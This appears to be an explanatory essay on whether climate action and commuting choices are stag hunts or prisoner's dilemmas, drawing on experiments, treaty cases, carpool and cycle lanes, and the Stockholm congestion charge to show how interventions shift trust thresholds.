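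Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi doubt that climate diplomacy is mainly a coordination problem. If it were, they argue, countries could announce that they would cooperate and then do so, and climate agreements wouldn't fail so often. But announcements may not be enough even in a stag hunt. In CORE Econ's coordination game, a country that intends to carry on as usual is better off if the other restricts emissions, so it would promise to cooperate whatever it planned to do. Its promise is therefore weak evidence of its plans. (The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. It doesn't apply to the commuter table, where a driver gains nothing by persuading someone else to cycle.) Climate agreements could therefore fail even if countries were in a stag hunt, so their failure doesn't show which game countries are playing.

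A treaty can also change the game. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, threatens to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) says the treaty succeeded because this threat turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A country loses little by staying out if few others have joined, but a lot if most have. The threat therefore lowers T and barely affects P, unlike a parking charge, which lowers both. Tariffs on countries that do too little about their emissions could have a similar effect.

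CORE Econ instead attributes the treaty's success to the fact that good substitutes for the chemicals already existed and the benefits for large industrial countries were clearer than they are for cutting greenhouse gases. Even with the same trade threat, a climate treaty would be harder to achieve.

Countries could instead threaten to go back to polluting if others do. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi show why this may fail in a worsening climate. If the damage becomes so bad that a country would rather restrict its emissions whatever others do, nobody will believe its threat. The prospect of future damage can therefore make cooperation harder now.

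### Whether a known danger line helps

If everyone knew exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, each country might see its own contribution as essential to preventing it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in an experiment published in 2014, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe. Players in groups of ten received €31 each. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost €15. The players made non-binding proposals and pledges, then chose their contributions once.

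For some groups, the number of chips needed was exactly 150. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Someone who contributed nothing while the others gave their fair shares would save that €6 but lose €15.75. If nobody else contributed, though, buying 15 chips would leave the player €5.25 worse off.

The game with a known danger line is therefore a stag hunt. If the other nine will either all do their share or all do nothing, the trust threshold is 35%. If they decide independently and all of them are needed, each must be about 89% likely to contribute. (The real game was a little more forgiving, because some players could give more than their share.)

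Other groups knew only a range within which the number would fall. An extra chip within that range makes catastrophe slightly less likely, and the narrower the range, the more each chip matters. The middle column below follows from the rules of the game:

| Chips needed | Expected value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
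| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player would buy one more only if the range was very narrow. A chip is worth ten times as much to the ten players together, which is more than it costs in every row. Wide uncertainty therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, Barrett's theory predicts that the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a range of about 16 chips. The results fit this prediction well, although there were only ten groups in each row. Even with the narrowest range, six of the ten groups failed, as can happen in a stag hunt.

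Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total was too low at the end, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew they needed $120. The rest knew only that the required amount was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a more precise warning halfway through.

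| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 needed | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but with ten groups in each condition, this rise was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with this warning gave the $132 needed to guarantee their safety, though this required only $22 from each player.

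Groups that received no warning contributed $101 on average, although selfish players would have given only about $11, the calculated Nash equilibrium. They could see what everyone gave in each round, which may have encouraged them to keep giving, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once. So people don't always free-ride, even when the payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Climate scientists are unlikely to locate the threshold for dangerous climate change as precisely as it was known in the most successful experimental conditions. Hurlstone and colleagues concluded that countries should write penalties into treaties rather than rely on fear of catastrophe to hold an agreement together.

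### What one person can do about the climate

One person's emissions barely change the climate. Suppose that giving up a flight costs someone $200 in lost enjoyment and prevents $400 of damage, spread evenly over eight billion people. The traveller's share of the benefit is five millionths of a cent. If a billion other people give up flying, the traveller gains from the better climate whether they fly or not, so R and T rise by the same amount and T stays $200 higher than R. The choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would gain if everyone gave up a flight, but a selfish traveller has no reason to join in, even if they trust the others to do so.

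This is a strong objection to describing all climate-friendly behaviour as a stag hunt. Cycling fits the model better because some of its benefits, such as drivers learning to watch for bicycles, are local and go mainly to other cyclists. Households that want a shared heating system for their street may also be in a stag hunt, if the system needs most of them to join and serves only those that do. In both cases, cooperating becomes more attractive relative to not cooperating when others cooperate.

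Social norms can have the same effect. Suppose the traveller would feel $300 worth of embarrassment about flying if everyone they knew had given it up, and proportionally less if fewer had. They would then give up the flight if more than two thirds of their acquaintances had done so. The climate benefit is still tiny, but the effective payoffs are now those of a stag hunt. The relevant group is the people whose opinion the traveller cares about, perhaps a few dozen out of eight billion.

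Carattini, Levin and Tavoni (2017), in *Cooperation in the climate commons*, defend a similar explanation of why people act on a global problem. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities often manage shared forests and fisheries without private ownership or government control. Ostrom argued that many people are conditional cooperators, so cooperation depends on trust. In experiments where free-riding always earns more, people typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money in the first round. Contributions later fall, but not to zero, and people who expect others to give more give more themselves. Carattini and colleagues conclude that some people may behave this way about the climate too, provided they agree on what is right and can see at least some of what others do.

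They also cite a United Nations count of about 200 climate initiatives by cities, companies and other groups, with more than 20,000 participants. This is evidence against the prediction that nobody will contribute to a global public good. It's weaker evidence of conditional cooperation, because some participants may have joined to save money or please customers.

#### Cooperation in games and at home

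If people treat the climate as they treat smaller social dilemmas, those who cooperate in laboratory games should also do more for the environment. Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*. They had 897 New Zealanders from a national survey play eight games online for real money, combined the results of four games into a single measure of cooperativeness, and compared it with the participants' survey answers.

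More cooperative people were slightly more likely to say that they had made sacrifices to protect the environment, such as driving less. The correlation was 0.10, so cooperativeness accounted for about 1% of the variation in the sacrifices people reported. The correlation between cooperativeness and belief in climate change was 0.16. Both relationships weakened when the researchers took account of which party people supported.

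One of the games in the measure was a stag hunt for four players. Each had 50 points and could put 30 into a shared project, which doubled the points if all four contributed and lost them otherwise. A contributor ended up with 80 points or 20, and anyone else kept 50. Contributing was worthwhile if there was at least an even chance that all three others would contribute. If they decided independently, each would have to be about 79% likely to do so.

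The combined measure doesn't show how important trust in others is for the environment. It includes a game in which one player decides how much money to give another, so expectations play no part. Someone could score highly because they are generous, because they trust others, or both. The study also relied on a single question about environmental sacrifices, and people don't always report their own behaviour accurately.

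#### Underestimating other people

Conditional cooperators may hold back because they expect too little cooperation from each other. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) cites a global survey by Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) as evidence that people significantly underestimate how much others support climate action.

In a stag hunt, this mistake alone could keep everyone in the worse equilibrium. For example, 80% of people in a town might act if they expected at least two thirds of the others to join them, but if everyone thinks that only half would, nobody acts. The inaction then seems to confirm this belief, because a neighbour who is waiting for others looks the same as one who doesn't care.

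The mistake matters less in a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game, where the best choice doesn't depend on what others do. Willingness in a survey can also mean different things, since some people may be willing to go first and others only to follow. (Whether correcting such beliefs changes behaviour is a question for experiments.)

Support for climate policy is a poor measure of willingness to act alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study covering 63 countries, found that average support for a range of climate policies was about 72%. But someone who votes for a carbon tax will pay it only if everyone else has to pay it too. A person might therefore support the tax but refuse to cut their own emissions voluntarily, whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

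### How far laboratory games resemble climate choices

Martin and colleagues reviewed 165 studies that use economic games to investigate climate cooperation. The most common type, used in 67 studies, was the threshold game, in which a group must reach a target to avoid a catastrophe. They conclude that these games suit treaty negotiations well but may not suit individual choices, because someone deciding whether to fly or eat meat faces no clear target.

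Most of the games also started from a neutral point, with no history of cooperation or free-riding, whereas real climate choices start in a world that already depends on fossil fuels. In a stag hunt, people who have seen others play safe have good reason to expect them to do so again. A laboratory group that cooperates from the first round therefore shows that people can stay in a good equilibrium, but not that they could escape from a bad one.

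Players in the games also usually knew exactly how their decisions affected the group, whereas people often don't know which of their habits cause the most emissions. Two of the studies found that cooperation in games may not be a good predictor of people's willingness to pay for real emission cuts.

Nearly all the games used money, but people who act for the climate may instead give up time, comfort or convenience. In one of the few exceptions, a study by Schütze and Wichardt, people contributed less and free-rode more when they had to contribute effort instead of money. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how readily people will take up cycling, which requires little money but considerable effort.

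## Choosing an intervention and checking that it lasts

Two commuters in a stag hunt who both drive don't trust each other enough to cycle. A town can lower the amount of trust they need or try to raise their trust. Protected lanes and driving charges change the payoffs, which lowers the trust threshold. Pledges, publicity and group rides are meant to raise trust without changing the payoffs.

Changing the payoffs can work even on people who expect very little of each other, but it usually costs money or loses votes. Raising trust is cheaper, but it won't change the choice of a commuter whose trust ends up just below the threshold.

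### What each measure does to the threshold

The table applies several measures to the two commuters, whose threshold starts at 2/3:

| Measure | R | S | T | P | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Protected lane that raises S to 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Driving charge of 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Driving charge of 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Bonus of 1 if both cycle | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
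| Driving charge of 2.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | None, as cycling is always better |
| Information campaign | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 67% |

A commuter who thinks the other commuter is 40% likely to cycle would switch from driving to cycling if the lane were built, because cycling would then be worth 2.1 on average and driving 2. The charge of 0.5 would not be enough, because driving would still be worth 1.5 and cycling only 1.2. A campaign alone would have to raise the commuter's estimate from 40% to 67%. Raising it to 55% would be enough if the campaign were combined with the charge.

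However large the bonus is, it can't remove the need for trust, because it does nothing for someone who cycles alone. Free breakfasts for a cycling club have this weakness. A cycle lane helps even a lone cyclist, and charging drivers more than 2 makes driving worse than cycling alone.

A charge too small to change anyone's behavior can make everybody worse off. If both commuters keep driving and pay the 0.5 charge, each gets 1.5 instead of 2, unless the town spends the money on something they value.

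These calculations treat each measure as changing only one thing. A real cycle lane would probably raise R as well as S. If it took space from cars, it would also lower T and P, which would reduce the threshold further but leave drivers worse off.

### Insurance that nobody needs to claim

Insurance could cover the risk of cooperating alone. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, proposed this for the companies and institutions that run the Internet's networks. A network that adopts a more secure way of routing data pays for the change immediately but gets little protection until others adopt it too.

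For the commuters, suppose that a policy costs 0.1 and pays 2.2 to anyone who cycles while the other drives. Whoever buys it has to cycle. Each commuter now has three choices:

| | Other commuter cycles | Other commuter drives |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive** | 2 | 2 |
| **Cycle without insurance** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cycle with insurance** | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Cycling with insurance is better than driving, whatever the other commuter does, so neither has a reason to drive. Once both realize this, each can expect the other to cycle. Buying insurance would then lower a commuter's payoff by 0.1 for no benefit, so both cycle without it, and the offer changes the outcome even though nobody accepts it.

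The second step requires a lot of confidence in the other person's reasoning, because with these numbers a commuter should buy the insurance unless they are more than 95% sure that the other will cycle. If both buy it, they still both cycle and neither can claim, so this isn't a problem in itself. The insurer loses money only if some people buy policies and others keep driving.

In a real city, that would happen on the first day. Some people live too far from work to cycle and will drive whatever the insurer offers. People who already cycle among cars would buy a policy and claim for journeys they were going to make anyway. Avramopoulos assumes that a third party can measure how much each player lost by cooperating and check who cooperated. That is reasonable when a network buys new equipment, but a third party can't measure how much a cyclist loses by having a frightening ride to work.

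A town could insure residents against losing the money they spend on switching to cycling. For example, it could promise to buy back new bicycles if fewer than a fifth of residents are cycling after a year. This would lower the threshold without removing it, since the town wouldn't compensate people for the unpleasant rides.

### A vote that binds only if enough people agree

Avramopoulos also proposed an election in which players can vote to cooperate. If everyone does, the votes become commitments, and anyone who fails to cooperate pays a penalty at least as large as the cost they avoided. If any player doesn't vote, nobody has to cooperate.

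A commuter loses nothing by voting and planning to drive if the vote fails. If everybody reasons this way, the vote succeeds and they all cycle. But the election doesn't guarantee this result. If two or more people don't vote, no single vote can change the outcome, so nobody gains by voting. Everyone driving is therefore still an equilibrium, but a weaker one, because a person can now move away from it by voting without risking anything.

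Avramopoulos recognised that unanimity is unrealistic in a large group, because one person may forget to vote or press the wrong button. He suggested binding people once enough of them agree, and compared the idea to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which collects pledges only if they reach a project's target.

The number of pledges to aim for depends on the tipping point. Suppose 100 colleagues meet each other on the road at random and have the payoffs in the commuter table. If 67 of them commit to cycling, each of the 67 has 66 cyclists among the other 99 colleagues, which is exactly the two-thirds tipping point. A sensible organiser would ask for 75 or 80 pledges, because some people will be ill and others will give up when it rains.

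Lowering the target is safe in a stag hunt because people who stay out of a successful vote will want to cycle anyway once they see that most of the others do. It is not safe in a prisoner's dilemma, such as when T is 3.5, because each colleague would like the others to reach the target without them. Requiring a unanimous vote avoids this problem, since nobody can benefit without joining.

Enforcement is the main obstacle. An employer could hold a deposit from each volunteer and return it to those who cycle on, say, 40 days out of 60. A city can't easily do this with strangers. It can ask for pledges, but they aren't binding without a penalty.

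### When a promise is believable

Robert Aumann argued against relying on promises, using a stag hunt with R = 9, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7. Someone who intends to play safe gets 8 instead of 7 if the other player cooperates, and so would promise to cooperate anyway. The promise therefore shouldn't change anyone's expectations. The same argument applies to some climate negotiations.

The objection applies only if T is greater than P, and in the commuter table both are 2. Real drivers gain a little from emptier roads, so the objection has some force outside the table.

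*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared the two cases in an experiment with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Participants played ten rounds for money, with a different opponent each time. In half of the sessions, both players first announced on their computers what they intended to do, but could then do something else.

| | T equal to P | T above P |
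|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | 1,000, 0, 800, 800 | 1,000, 0, 900, 700 |
| Both cooperated, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Promises to cooperate that were kept | 87% | 45% |

People promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but in the second they broke more than half of their promises, as we would expect from Aumann's argument. The games also differ in how much trust they require, with thresholds of 80% and 87.5%. This might explain some of the gap, but probably not much, because people behaved almost identically in the two games when they couldn't send messages.

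*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment in Barcelona in which messages worked much better. It used three stag hunts with T above P and thresholds of 67%, 83% and 87.5%. One player in each pair wrote down what they intended to do, and the other read the message before both chose. Both players cooperated 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% in games without messages. Messages worked as well in the hardest game as in the easiest, even though the hardest had the same threshold as the game in which messages mostly failed in Manchester.

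In the stag hunts, the Barcelona students' notes were believable because a sender who expected the other player to believe the promise did best by keeping it. Honesty alone does not explain why they kept their promises. When Charness had them play a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the notes promised cooperation, but only about one in ten of the students who promised it cooperated.

When senders had to choose their action before writing the note, the results were erratic and not much better than with no notes. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling when people decide what to do before they speak, but less so when they speak first. Once people have decided to drive, they can only tell the truth or lie about it, but before then they can still make a promise to cycle come true. An employer should therefore ask for cycling pledges before staff renew their parking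 permits.

Experiments disagree on whether everyone needs to speak. Charness got excellent results when only one player in each pair sent a message. Russell Cooper and colleagues, who used a game with T equal to P, found that in later rounds both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% with a message from one player and 90% with messages from both. The difference may come from the students, the handwritten notes or the payoffs, but no one has yet isolated the cause.

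Commuters can also watch one another. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares sending messages with seeing what a partner did in the previous round. Messages worked better than observation in games where players had good reason to believe them, and worse in games where they didn't. If emptier roads give drivers a strong reason to encourage others to cycle, even when they don't plan to cycle themselves, their pledges are harder to believe, and a full bicycle rack at the office should be more persuasive than a page of signatures.

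### Correcting what people believe about each other

If people in a stag hunt underestimate how many others would cooperate, accurate information could be enough to change what they do. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues tested this in the United States by telling some participants how many Americans say they try to fight global warming, a share that people tend to underestimate. These participants gave more money to a climate charity than those who were not told. This shows that correcting beliefs can affect a costly choice, but a donation helps the climate by the same amount whatever other people give, so the participants may have been following a norm rather than responding to the payoffs of a stag hunt.

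In 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported an experiment in Saudi Arabia that tracked what people did in their own lives. Most young married men in the sample privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed, so they feared more disapproval than they would have met. Learning the true figure raised the share of men who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. Several months later, the wives of men who had learned the figure were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

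In a town where hardly anyone cycles, it would be more useful to publish how many residents would cycle if half of the others did than how many cycle now, provided that a survey has found the first number and it is higher than people think. Announcing that 4% of residents cycle to work discourages the rest by showing them that driving is normal.

Van Vugt (1996), in *Social Dilemmas and Transportation Decisions*, gave a similar explanation for why environmental campaigns had done little to change how people travel. He argued that such campaigns must also convince people that enough others will leave their cars at home. But he warned that this message could backfire with self-interested commuters, who may conclude that the roads will be clear. In his experiment, self-interested people who trusted others were less keen on public transport than self-interested people who didn't. Campaigns aimed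 at self-interested commuters should mention speed and comfort.

Information also fails if lack of trust isn't the problem. In one field experiment described by the British Psychological Society, researchers sent 15,000 letters to employees about a carpooling service. Only 33 people registered, and three of them were actively carpooling a month later. Sending another group details of suitable partners and a reminder that sharing a car saves money didn't increase carpooling either. The letters made it easier to find a partner, but they couldn't make sharing a car as convenient as driving alone.

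#### Riding to school together

A bike bus is a group of children who cycle to school with adults on a fixed route, picking up others along the way. It avoids most of the coordination problem because parents can see at the meeting point whether the group has turned up, so they don't have to guess. If it hasn't, the family has lost a few minutes and can still take the car. The children also benefit from each other's presence, because drivers notice a group of twenty more easily than a lone cyclist.

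In 2017, Jason Mendoza and colleagues reported a small randomised trial of such rides, called bicycle trains, with 54 children at four schools in Seattle. The share of school journeys made by bicycle rose by about 45 percentage points among children offered the rides, compared with those who weren't. Adults led the rides, so the trial can't separate the effect of other children's company from that of an escort. It also can't show whether the children would have kept cycling without the adults.

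### A fast lane that solo drivers ignored

In October 1993, the Dutch government opened Europe's first carpool lane on the A1, a congested motorway leading to Amsterdam. In the morning, only buses, motorcycles and cars carrying at least three people could use it. Tests before the opening suggested that the lane would save these vehicles about 20 minutes.

Van Vugt, Van Lange and colleagues (1996), in *How a Structural Solution to a Real-World Social Dilemma Failed*, surveyed commuters a month before the carpool lane opened on the A1 and again a month after. They recruited drivers at petrol stations on the A1 and on the A2, a similarly congested motorway without a carpool lane. Of the 192 people who answered both surveys, 172 drove alone at first, and none of them had switched to carpooling by the second survey.

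The solo drivers had also become less interested in carpooling. On a scale from 1 (a strong preference for driving alone) to 7 (a strong preference for carpooling), their answers changed as follows:

| | Before the lane opened | After it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway with the lane | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Motorway without the lane | 2.59 | 2.13 |

Van Vugt and colleagues had predicted that drivers stuck in traffic beside the carpool lane would justify their choice by turning against carpooling. Drivers on the A1 did come to value flexibility more and low travel costs less. But the preference for carpooling fell nearly as much on the A2, where drivers weren't stuck beside a carpool lane. News coverage may have caused the decline, since 16 of the 22 newspaper articles the researchers sampled were negative.

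Transport officials thought the lane was doing well. In *Opening Europe's First High Speed HOV Facility on Route A1 in Amsterdam*, Boender and a colleague from the transport ministry reported that its use had grown from about 1,000 vehicles a morning in November to 1,200 in April, and that traffic jams on the A1 did not last as long as before. They complained of "empty lane syndrome", in which a freely moving lane looks unused to the people queuing next to it.

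The two accounts are compatible. A count of vehicles doesn't measure how many of their occupants used to drive alone. Many were probably in carpools or on buses before the lane existed, and 13% of the vehicles were motorcycles. The survey was small and ended after a month, which is very little time to find two partners with the same working hours.

The lane failed politically. Solo drivers won a court challenge against it, and the government closed it to carpoolers less than a year after it opened. According to Heidemij Advies' *Carpoolwisselstrook A1/A6* (1996), the road authority turned it into an ordinary reversible lane.

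The lane's payoff was like the bonus that two commuters get only if both cycle. It rewarded groups of three but did nothing for a person who wanted to share a car and couldn't find anyone. Nearly 80% of the solo drivers rated their chances of being able to carpool at 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale. Some may have been making excuses, but a planner should still ask drivers whether they could carpool before spending money on a lane. The officials estimated that reserving the lane for carpools cost an extra $6 million.

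### Cycle lanes and driving charges in practice

A protected cycle lane, unlike the carpool lane, is useful to the first person who tries it. In the spring of 2020, many European cities responded to the pandemic by marking out temporary cycle lanes within weeks. Sebastian Kraus and Nicolas Koch compared bicycle counts in 106 cities, some of which had built such lanes, and estimated that the lanes increased cycling by between 11% and 48%. The cities did not choose at random whether to build them, and cycling may have been about to grow anyway in those that acted fastest. Still, the speed of the change suggests that many people had been waiting for a safer route rather than for their neighbours to start cycling.

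New bike lanes often take space from cars. *Planning Bike Lanes with Data* describes a method for choosing routes that accounts for the resulting congestion, and applies it to Chicago. It estimates that 25 miles of well-chosen lanes would raise the share of commuters who cycle from 3.6% to 6.1% and make car journeys at most 9.4% longer. Three simpler rules can lead to less cycling and worse congestion.

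Slower traffic lowers the threshold for cycling, just as a charge does, but the town collects no money from it. A planner who counts only new cyclists would ignore the delays that a cycle lane can cause drivers.

A road charge raises money that can pay for better public transport. *Optimal Urban Transportation Policy* (Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024) uses records of journeys in Chicago to model road charges together with bus and train services. In the model, the best charge without any changes to public transport was 38 cents per kilometre. It benefited the city as a whole, mainly by reducing congestion and pollution, but left travellers slightly worse off even if the government gave all the money back to them. When the city could also spend the money on public transport, the best policy made buses and trains almost free and about a third more frequent, and travellers gained overall.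 Middle-income residents still lost, because they relied most on cars.

New York began charging most cars $9 at busy times to enter Manhattan below 60th Street in January 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. That is good evidence that drivers respond to prices, but little evidence of whether they are in a stag hunt, because people in a prisoner's dilemma also drive less when driving costs more.

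Voters may block a measure that would work. Van Vugt asked Dutch commuters to rate policies from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour). Policies that left people free to drive, such as better public transport, averaged 5.42, while those that restricted driving, such as removing parking spaces, averaged 3.62. Doing nothing was even less popular, at 3.14. Commuters who trusted others less were also less willing to accept restrictions, perhaps because they doubted that restrictions would work. Measures that would remove the need for trust may therefore be hardest to pass in towns where people trust each other little.

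### What happens when the measure ends

If a charge on driving gets everyone cycling in a stag hunt, the town can abolish the charge and people should keep cycling, because everyone cycling is an equilibrium. They should go back to their cars if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The town can therefore learn more about which game people are playing by removing a measure than it did by introducing it.

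The two invented cities with different ranges of personal thresholds show what to look for. Suppose that each offers a benefit to cyclists for a year, which lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount, and then withdraws it:

| City and size of the reduction | Share who cycle before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people, 4 points | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similar people, 8 points | 0% | 100% | 100% |
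| Varied people, 8 points | 20% | 36% | 20% |

In the city of similar people, the larger benefit is no longer needed once it has pushed cycling past the tipping point. The varied city has no tipping point, so the benefit must continue for its effect to last.

Stockholm ran almost exactly this test. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers for crossing a ring around the centre, and the number of cars crossing it fell by about 22%. When the charge stopped, as planned, most of the traffic came back, but Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues, who reviewed the first five years, found that traffic stayed 5% to 10% below its level before the trial. After a referendum, the city made the charge permanent in August 2007, and traffic fell again by about a fifth.

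Most of the cars returned, which is evidence that the trial did not move Stockholm to a second equilibrium. Drivers who dislike paying and have varied reasons for driving would also be expected to return. Many of them had switched to public transport rather than bicycles, so the result is not direct evidence about cycling.

Between a quarter and a half of the original reduction lasted without the charge, at least for a while, but this is harder to interpret. Some neighbourhoods or workplaces may have passed a tipping point of their own. But the city had also added bus services for the trial and kept them running until the end of 2006, so for several months the alternatives to driving were still better than before the trial.

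#### Habit, learning and new bicycles

Habit is the most obvious rival explanation. Someone who has taken the bus every morning for seven months may keep doing so without thinking about it, whatever other people do. Temporary measures can also help people discover better options. After a strike closed much of the London Underground for two days in 2014, Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about 5% of commuters kept using the new route they had been forced to try. That route was better for them whether or not anyone else switched. Similarly, a person who buys a good bicycle during a trial changes their own payoffs for years.

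Trying something new is often not enough, though. In another example described by the British Psychological Society, offering more than 7,000 employees a free week of bus travel did not increase registrations afterwards. A week may be too short to form a habit, or the employees may have learned that they preferred their cars.

Newcomers can help separate these explanations. Somebody who moves to the city after the charge ends has no habit from it and learned nothing during it. If newcomers cycle as much as similar residents who lived through the trial, and more than newcomers did before it, the city itself has probably changed. If only residents who lived through the trial keep cycling, habit or learning is the more likely explanation. The comparison works only if the city hasn't improved its cycle lanes in the meantime, because better lanes would lead newcomers to cycle more too.

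The size of the initial increase in cycling can also help show whether a lasting change comes from a tipping point or from habit. If there is a tipping point, a district pushed past it should keep its new cyclists after the measure ends and perhaps gain more, while a district that stops just short should lose nearly all of them. If habit is the cause, each district should keep roughly the same fraction of its increase. A town could look for this difference by trying a benefit of different sizes in a dozen districts, but a single citywide trial can't reveal it.

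#### Why going back to driving proves less

Cycling may collapse after a trial even in a real stag hunt. The measure may have been too small to reach the tipping point, as with the reduction of 4 points, or it may have reached the tipping point without changing what people expect. The second explanation may be why van Huyck and colleagues' laboratory groups stopped cooperating once cooperation had a cost again. The players had seen one another cooperate, but only when it had no cost.

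The same could happen to commuters who know when a charge will end. If each expects the others to start driving again that day, driving is the best response, and the expectation comes true. Stockholm's drivers knew from the start that the charge would stop in July.

A town can reduce this danger by withdrawing a measure gradually. In the commuter table, lowering the charge from 2.5 to 1.5, then to 0.5 and then to zero raises the threshold from zero to 17%, 50% and 67%. People can see that others are still cycling before each further cut requires more trust. The town should count cyclists at every stage and pause the withdrawal if the number starts to drop.

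The town should also ask people how many others they expect to be cycling a month after the measure ends. If most residents expect more cyclists than the town thought were needed to make cycling worthwhile, but still return to their cars, the town misjudged their payoffs, and more reassurance won't help. If they expect few others to cycle, the town may have been right to treat the choice as a stag hunt but ended the measure too soon.
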